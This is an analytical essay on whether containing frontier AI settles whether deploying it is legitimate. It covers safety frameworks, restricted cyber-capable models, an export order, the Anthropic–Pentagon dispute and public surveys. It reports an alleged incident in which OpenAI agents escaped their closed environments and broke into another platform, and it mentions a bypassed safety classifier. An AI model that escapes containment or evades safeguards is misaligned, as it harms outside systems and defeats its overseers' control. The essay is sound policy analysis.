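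Both papers address only whether people could keep control, and neither draws the operator's conclusion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom addressed the missing premise, warning that an oracle working exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, and that this power "might be illegitimate".

For some questions, confinement comes close to being enough. A mathematician could ask an oracle for a proof and run a simple program that checks every step. A wrong proof would fail the check, and hardly anyone would have a complaint about a correct one. (A proof that showed how to break common encryption would be an exception.)

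### Biosafety levels as a model for AI

AI companies cannot sell a model that is kept completely isolated, so they looked for containment they could adjust to the danger. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said it had loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no serious risk, such as a chess program, ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

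The comparison is useful for deciding how careful to be, but biologists often know roughly what a microbe can do from past outbreaks, while a developer has to build a new model to find out what it can do.

A biosafety level also describes how to contain something. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, on the day the model went on sale. Those protections include classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, and measures against theft. They restrict what customers can do with the model, but Anthropic sells the model for its ordinary effects on the world, so in European terms the sale is closer to releasing a modified crop than to keeping a microbe in a steel tank.

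Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels on biosafety levels but did not adopt the other institutions that oversee biological research. A biosafety level has never been the only approval such research needs. An American scientist with an excellent laboratory may also need approval from an ethics board, and since July 2026 cannot get federal money for some experiments at all.

Anthropic has since dropped much of the analogy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps the levels as names for present safeguards but calls lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". Anthropic now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, which is closer to a safety case.

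### From a threshold to a deployment

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, before Anthropic last rewrote its policy. METR says the policies aim to keep the risks of the most advanced models "at an acceptable level".

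The procedure is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole engineering process without human help. The steps are roughly these:

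1. Staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or asks for better safeguards or different conditions.
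5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

The group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". It has no option to find the safeguards adequate and still recommend that OpenAI not deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership can reject a recommendation, but the framework includes no test for judging a deployment's purpose.

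OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, has a similar step. Once the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be deployed under this Frontier Governance Framework".

This has a gap as an argument for deployment. OpenAI should not deploy a model that is too dangerous, and its safeguards have made this model safe enough, but those premises justify deployment only if severe danger is the only possible objection. Similarly, a restaurant owner who gets rid of the rats in the kitchen has removed one reason not to open, but is still not entitled to open in somebody else's building.

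OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so many objections to a model could fall outside that definition. The benefits agency's fraud-scoring model would never reach one of OpenAI's thresholds, however many honest claimants it flagged.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works similarly. If a model reaches none of the thresholds, DeepMind deems it to pose "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". If the model reaches one, DeepMind has to apply safeguards and judge the remaining risk. For the more serious thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, DeepMind must also write a safety case before most external releases.

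A charitable reader would take adequate safeguards to be one necessary condition for release among several. Google DeepMind limits its framework to severe risks and leaves other risks to Google's wider practices. Anthropic similarly points to its usage policy and its research on effects on society. On that reading, the companies openly address only whether a model is adequately contained, not whether its deployment is legitimate. They would conflate the two questions only if they cited an adequate safeguard as a complete reason for release, or if there were no other stage at which a model could be stopped because of a bad purpose.

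Since February 2025, Google's AI Principles have said that the company will develop AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. (The previous version also listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons.) But the safety framework does not require anyone to show that a particular model passes that test.

### Where benefits count

Google DeepMind's framework takes benefits into account when setting security for model weights. DeepMind recommends a level of security for each kind of dangerous model, but it may accept less if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It also recommends against very strong security for models that could greatly help hackers, partly because such security would hinder innovation. A large benefit can therefore justify weaker containment under the framework, even though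 a doubtful benefit is not grounds for stopping a release.

Anthropic comes closest to applying the separate test in radiation law. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether and why it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". This requirement concerns purpose, so a company that applied it honestly could conclude that a well-protected model was not worth having.

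The test is still much weaker than a British justification decision. It covers only catastrophic risks, so it need not count wrongful freezes or lost jobs. The company that earns the revenue also estimates the benefit, whereas radiation law requires the minister to be separate from the promoters. The test can also come too late, because a Risk Report covers models that are already in use. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy does not expressly require it to weigh the benefits again.

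Outside reviewers might help. Anthropic must bring in at least one when a report on its most capable class of models omits information a safety researcher would need. The reviewer may dispute any of the report's key claims, which could include the claim that the benefits justify the risks, but cannot block the model.

The three companies also differ in who decides and in how much their rivals' behaviour matters:

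| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Effect of rivals' models | Can help to justify going ahead, with approval from the board and a trust | Can lower the safeguards required, on three conditions | Can be evidence that a release adds little risk |
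| Role of benefits | The company explains whether they justify the risks | Part of the company's mission, with no separate test | Can justify weaker security for the weights |

In each case, the company decides how much risk is acceptable for everyone else. None of the three frameworks sets a maximum probability of catastrophe comparable to the yearly limits on deaths that Britain's Health and Safety Executive published. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure the company has to be. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls DeepMind's section on governance "thin" and finds little external accountability.

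Anthropic recognises that a company should not be the final judge, and thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties would be better placed than the company to judge whether a model is under control, but someone would also have to ask them to judge whether people want it.

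### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

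Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that, because of this finding and an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and still had its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

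On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to receive that rating. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release and called it the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed".

The episode is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, since OpenAI delayed valuable research and used a lot of computing on safeguards. But the public got the model 27 days after the company first suspected that it was in the most dangerous category. During that time, OpenAI's framework required it to ask whether the protections were strong enough, but not whether a model with these abilities should be on general sale.

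OpenAI said it wanted such models because it believes they should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. That may well be right, and if it is, a long inquiry into Astra's purpose could have left hospitals and power companies with flaws they might otherwise have fixed. But OpenAI stated this as a belief. Under the framework, a finding that attackers would gain more than defenders from the way it released Astra would have mattered only as evidence about severe harm, and a finding that defenders gained almost nothing would not have mattered at all.

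### The less careful rival

Anthropic's more ambitious argument tries to explain why it should build dangerous models at all. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The company gave up the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

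The argument has four premises:

1. Other companies will build equally dangerous models whatever this one does.
2. They will be less careful.
3. The world is safer if a careful company stays among the leaders.
4. A company may do something dangerous if this makes the world safer overall.

The company claims a good purpose. If its premises are true, they support going ahead even with imperfect containment, so the company is not mistaking containment for permission. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

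The fourth premise raises a familiar problem in ethics. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research much more enthusiastically. Williams denied that George should obviously accept, because he thought what George himself does matters as well as what happens. Still, if George could prevent thousands of deaths by accepting, many people would want him to. The premise is plausible when the stakes are high and the effect is fairly certain.

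A careful AI company may or may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is 10% without the company. Its own models add 1 percentage point, but its research and example make its rivals safer and remove 3, leaving 8%. By this count, the company seems to have done a great deal of good. But its presence may also make everyone hurry, and nobody knows how to measure that effect. If the hurry adds 2.5 points, the total is 10.5% and the world would have been better off without the company.

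The industry's history suggests that companies founded to be more careful could have a substantial effect on the AI race. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, partly over safety. Each new company that wanted to be more careful gave the others another competitor. This makes it harder to treat the race as inevitable, though it does not prove that AI would have advanced more slowly without these companies.

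A company can also easily believe that its rivals are less careful. If three developers each think they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, but all three will use that belief to justify carrying on. Outsiders would need to be able to compare the developers' precautions to judge who is right. If Anthropic relies on this justification when the general level of risk is high, it has to publish such a comparison, as far as it knows the facts. It must also admit when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must approve the report. These requirements are useful, but everyone who applies them belongs to the company's own system of governance.

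A good reason to build a frontier model does not justify every product that uses it. Anthropic might need an advanced model for safety research, but that does not explain why anyone should use the model to score benefit claimants. The company could reply that sales pay for the research, but that argument would justify any profitable use.

OpenAI and DeepMind cite rivals more narrowly, as a reason to lower their own safeguard requirements. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its requirements. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

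Staying stronger than the weakest developer is an undemanding standard by itself. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 50% of attempts to get help with a weapon and OpenAI's stop 90%. If the two fail independently, someone who tries both models will succeed with at least one 55% of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 60%, they would still be stronger than the rival's, but that chance would rise to 70%. The condition about overall risk should rule this out, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how well OpenAI estimates that risk.

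The argument from competition should also lapse when there is no competitor, and Anthropic accepts this, though it could be expensive. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it promises to delay until it has "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. But a company with no competitor has lost its main reason for building the model. Anthropic's remaining condition is about containment, and it does not promise to ask, at that point, whether anyone wants it to continue.

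Even if sound, the argument would show only that going ahead does less harm than stopping, not that the company has the authority to decide for everyone else. Like a government that uses an unauthorised system in an emergency, the company would still have to seek that authority afterwards. A developer that sincerely relies on the argument should want laws that bind its rivals too, since these would remove the need for it. Whenever Anthropic uses the argument, it has to report what it has done to encourage such laws, so the public can at least check whether it is acting as the argument implies it should.

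### Claude's constitution on legitimate power

AI developers do sometimes write about legitimacy. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should think and act. In a section on concentrated power, Anthropic asks Claude not to help individuals or small groups, including Anthropic, gain extreme and illegitimate control.

Anthropic argues that people who seize power have always needed "many human hands", and that tyranny was harder because soldiers, officials and ordinary employees could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems replace those people, nobody may be left to refuse, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in their place. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether those using it acquired it by a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account,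 and whether they are acting openly.

Legitimacy concerns who has the right to do something, so a perfectly secure AI deployment could still be illegitimate. For example, a general could keep a copy of Claude well guarded while using it to plan a coup.

In the constitution, Anthropic also calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet", and again argues that someone less careful would otherwise lead. It concedes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It claims the final say over Claude's training because current laws and norms make it responsible, and says explicitly that this is not because of any special virtue or wisdom.

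Anthropic bases its authority on being Claude's lawful developer. That gives it a good claim to decide how to train Claude, but a weaker one to decide whether the world should have systems far more capable than people, because hardly any legislature has considered that question.

Claude's refusals are also a weaker check than a soldier's, because whoever controls Claude's weights could retrain it, while a general cannot quickly change what an army's soldiers believe is right. The check therefore depends on Anthropic's internal controls. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should have rules and monitoring strict enough to stop even their chief executive from misusing it. If such controls worked, they would protect the public from an executive acting alone, but not from a bad decision the company made under its own rules.

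### Amodei and Lovely on democratic control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the authority should ultimately come from democratic institutions. On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that rival executives were objecting to a view they thought common at Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied holding that view and wrote that a constant theme of his essays was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes".

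The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that Amodei has already made the most important decision. Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process "would start with deciding whether to build it". Companies instead ask the public how to adjust a technology they have already chosen to develop. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles Claude follows, but they did not ask whether Claude should exist, and Anthropic decided what to do with the answers.

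Lovely also collects Amodei's earlier remarks. In a podcast in February, Amodei suggested that representative governments could contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this today because legislatures are so slow. In a September essay, he wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". The same month, when a CBS interviewer asked if he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, which he expected to take years to arrange. He worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

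That worry is reasonable, and Lovely does not really answer it, but does identify a serious problem with the timing. Amodei has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about that, and right that joint oversight will take years, democratic institutions will get their say after the main decision has been made.

Some of Lovely's other points are weaker. "No one voted for this" is true of most technologies, including ones that people later came to value, and elected governments could have stopped Anthropic but have not. Their inaction is poor evidence of consent, though, since legislators may not have taken up the question yet. Lovely's claim that the public would vote against AI if it could is a prediction. Lovely also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say. The comparison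 makes private control look alarming, but the American government built the first atomic bombs in secret and without asking voters, so state ownership would not guarantee democratic consent either.

Amodei's best reply would be to repeat that other companies and countries will build powerful AI anyway, so voters would have no more control if Anthropic closed tomorrow. This is a good reply to the demand that one company stop, but it does not answer a demand that legislatures decide for all of them. The Statement on Superintelligence made that broader demand in 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

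Lovely suggests that the public could decide something more specific than whether to have AI, namely whether to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors with little human help. This question is much more manageable, and a citizens' assembly or a referendum could consider it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for models that can automate AI research, so they already have to watch for the point at which the question becomes urgent. A model that crosses one of these thresholds must currently have stronger safeguards, and a legislature could also require public authorisation at that point.

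## Restricted frontier models: what the disputes were about

In 2026, while bills on frontier models were still pending in Congress, the parties to disputes over restricted models relied on a company's list of partners, export controls, procurement law and California's law on unfair business practices. A useful test for each dispute is whether the objection would remain if containment had worked perfectly.

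### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because criminals could use the same ability, Anthropic did not plan to put the model on general sale and gave access only to organisations that would use it for defence. It started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

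Anthropic chose the recipients. On 2 June it announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, which were underrepresented in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each new member had to meet the company's security requirements, and that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

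The security requirements serve containment, since a careless partner could let a thief use the model. Ranking organisations by how much harm an attack on them would do is a judgement about whose protection matters most. The two criteria can conflict when, for example, a small water company with one overworked technician badly needs help but may be unable to meet the security requirements.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, pointed out that an organisation outside the coalition could not get the model, whatever its budget, security or intended use. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced tools of this kind. If the number is 200,000, the coalition's first 200 members were 0.1% of them.

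Perfect containment would not resolve a complaint from the other 999, because they would be objecting that the restriction keeps them out. That complaint is weaker than it sounds, because a hospital that runs Linux benefits when a Glasswing partner fixes Linux, and by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the hospital gets no help with software that only it uses. Security companies that compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, could also complain that Anthropic had given their rivals an advantage.

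Somebody had to choose the first recipients quickly, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and a new public body might have spent most of that time hiring staff. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have made the first choices, but not for it to keep choosing indefinitely. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for the work. In October, it expanded its own verification programme to three levels of access, for which security teams can apply. Letting teams apply is fairer than relying on invitations, but Anthropic still runs the programme.

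### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered even citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

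EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said officials had given it no details of their concern. The company understood that officials believed someone could bypass a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

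If Anthropic understood the government correctly, the objection was about containment, and a safeguard that nobody could bypass would have removed it. But the order banned access by nationality, which did not fit that problem very well. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one, while a Japanese hospital trying to repair its own software would lose access. The ban makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign intelligence services, but outsiders could not tell whether they did without seeing the letter.

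Anthropic objected to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This objection would hold even if containment were perfect. It would also hold if the safeguard really was broken, because a company cannot easily contest a finding that nobody has explained to it. Officials could reply that explaining the weakness would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep the technique from the public but a weaker reason to keep it from the company that has to fix it.

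The customers had a simpler complaint. They had lost two products they were using, and nobody had accused them of anything.

The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026). By then, it had authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, so the government, like Anthropic before it, was choosing who could use a restricted model.

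### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test of whether containment settles legitimacy, because Claude ran on secured government systems and the two sides still disagreed about its purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, officials cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

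Military users had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no access to the military systems that ran its model. Once it had supplied a finished model, it could not change it, shut it down or read what people typed into it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. Anthropic therefore could not enforce its two prohibitions technically, or find out directly whether someone had broken them. Tight containment protected the military's secrets, but it also removed a possible check on how the military used the model.

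In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

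The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that Claude was not reliable enough to operate them, which a better model might fix but a more secure network would not. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is another reliability problem. But Anthropic further argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". That objection would remain even if Claude never made a mistake and no file ever leaked, because some people do not want the government to compile a file on every citizen, even if only the government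 can read it.

The Pentagon had a serious argument about legitimacy too. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His complaint resembles the one about the unelected contractor who sets the threshold for the fraud-scoring model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) raises concerns about the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

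Still, refusing to sell a product for one purpose does not give a company control of the military, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Pentagon's promise to stay within the law is also less reassuring when the company's complaint is that the law is out of date.

The Pentagon may not have wanted to do either of the disputed things. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, the two sides mostly disagreed about who had the right to set the limits.

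In court, however, the Pentagon had to argue that Anthropic might tamper with Claude. In its main memorandum, it warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It also described how an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Media reports linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

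Two courts then reached different results:

- **California, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside one of the two designations. She found that the company had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In her view, officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment. She noted that the Pentagon had gone on negotiating with the company it called a threat, and that officials were discussing work on Mythos with it.
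- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported.

The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because they applied different laws. Lin applied a law about sabotage by an "adversary". Katsas applied a broader 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person" and, as the majority read it, does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions and that its control came through training new versions rather than through a hidden switch. But the Pentagon would eventually need those new versions, so the judges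 thought it could reasonably worry about what Anthropic would train them to refuse.

The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin thought it was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court thought it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law covers deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is strong because the majority's reading lets officials treat a disagreement about purpose as a security risk. The California nuclear case raised a similar problem, since a state that feared reactors had to argue about their cost.

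The designation under the 2018 law remains in place. In September, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the switch to other suppliers for classified work was nearly complete. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

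Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose a supplier that does not object to either use.

### The July escape and the November lawsuit

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents got out of the closed environments where OpenAI was running them, reached the internet and broke into another organisation's online platform. It also alleges that OpenAI took days to notice.

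Containment nearly settles this case. The platform's owner had a complaint only because the agents left where OpenAI had put them and broke in. It does not matter how worthwhile OpenAI's work was or who had approved it. OpenAI needed stronger barriers and faster detection.

The plaintiffs used the escape to open a much broader case. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) announced it as an attempt to stop the companies from developing advanced AI. The introduction to the complaint makes several claims, which depend on failed control to different degrees:

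| The plaintiffs' claim | What would remain under perfect containment |
|---|---|
| AI agents have escaped and attacked outside systems | Nothing |
| The companies do not understand their models well enough to control them | Very little, since the models could not get out of control |
| AI that improves itself could become impossible to control | Nothing, if the controls also held for its successors |
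| Models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons | Little, if access controls stopped every malicious user |
| The companies carry on although they expect a serious chance of disaster | An objection to any disaster that authorised users could cause |

The last claim comes closest to an objection to the practice itself. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company that expects such risks is imposing them on billions of people who have not agreed to them and whom it might never be able to compensate.

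That is a good objection, and it does not depend on showing that a disaster has already happened. But like other complaints about risk without consent, it would be much weaker if the companies could make the risk tiny.

The plaintiffs conclude that the companies "must be stopped", which is an objection to the practice itself, but their reasons are mostly about control. A company that could prove its containment was perfect could answer nearly all of them. Someone who objects that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give a few executives too much power would need a different argument.

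The plaintiffs may have been sensible to emphasize control, because a judge can examine evidence that an agent broke into a database but would struggle to decide whether society wants superintelligence. If they lose on control, however, the ruling could be mistaken for a finding that development is legitimate.

### Models that only their developer uses

An unreleased model usually has fewer users than any product, and the developer knows who they are. It also needs the least outside permission. Even California's SB 53, which covers internal use, does not require developers to get anyone's approval before that use begins.

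For example, in the weeks before it announced Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It reported flaws to the software's maintainers. For many that were still unfixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

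Even if none of this leaked, a private company knew for several weeks how to break into a large share of the world's computers, and most of their owners did not know this. That is the kind of one-sided power that Lazar describes.

Anthropic has a good defence. Security researchers have long looked for flaws without asking everyone who uses the software, and a public request for permission would have alerted criminals. Anthropic also briefed senior officials before giving outsiders the model, although briefing officials is different from needing their consent. The defence works because the company reported the flaws it found. If it had kept them secret to sell to a spy agency, its containment could have been just as good, and an auditor who checked only containment would not have noticed the difference.

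Outside authorities occasionally intervene. The June export order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so for 18 days the government was helping to decide who inside the company could use its models. But the order distinguished between employees by nationality, so if an American and a Canadian engineer had been doing the same work for the same reason, only the Canadian would have needed a licence.

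Nor does keeping a model internal guarantee that only insiders bear the risk, as the July escape showed.

It would be excessive for a legislature to require outside approval for every internal use. A company should not have to wait for a hearing before using an unreleased model to tidy up its own code. The case for approval is much stronger when the work gives the company power over outsiders, as searching for flaws in their software does, or when the company uses the model to build a more capable successor.

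### How far the cases generalise

The Pentagon dispute is a fairly clear example of how a well-contained AI deployment can still be illegitimate. People could object to mass surveillance without supposing that Claude would leak.

These cases don't show how often this happens. They all date from 2026 and involve American companies, and most involve Anthropic. They also attracted attention because somebody objected. If a hospital installs a secure model to sort its appointment letters and nobody objects, there will be no lawsuit. There could be thousands of such deployments for each one that ends up in court, or many that people would object to if they knew about them.

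Winning in court also does not show that a party was right about the purpose. The D.C. Circuit's judges disagreed about what "manipulate" means in a procurement law, so a person could agree with Katsas about that word and with Amodei about surveillance.

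## Surveys and experiments on public acceptance

Lawsuits show what a few determined people object to, while surveys cover the wider public and can help show how often the difference between containment and legitimacy matters in practice. If most people would accept any AI system that experts had shown to be safe, a developer with excellent containment would rarely face public opposition. If many people would still refuse, containment would leave much of the dispute unresolved. Either result would be evidence only of sociological legitimacy, since a majority can be wrong about what is rightful.

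### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under its *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban would last until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. They include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and eight Nobel laureates, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

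Because the two conditions are separate, the public could still refuse superintelligence after scientists had agreed that it was safe. The signatories seem to differ in how much they care about public consent. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", a description that leaves out the public. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that no developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK". A proof of safety might satisfy Russell, but Aguirre would still want someone to ask the public.

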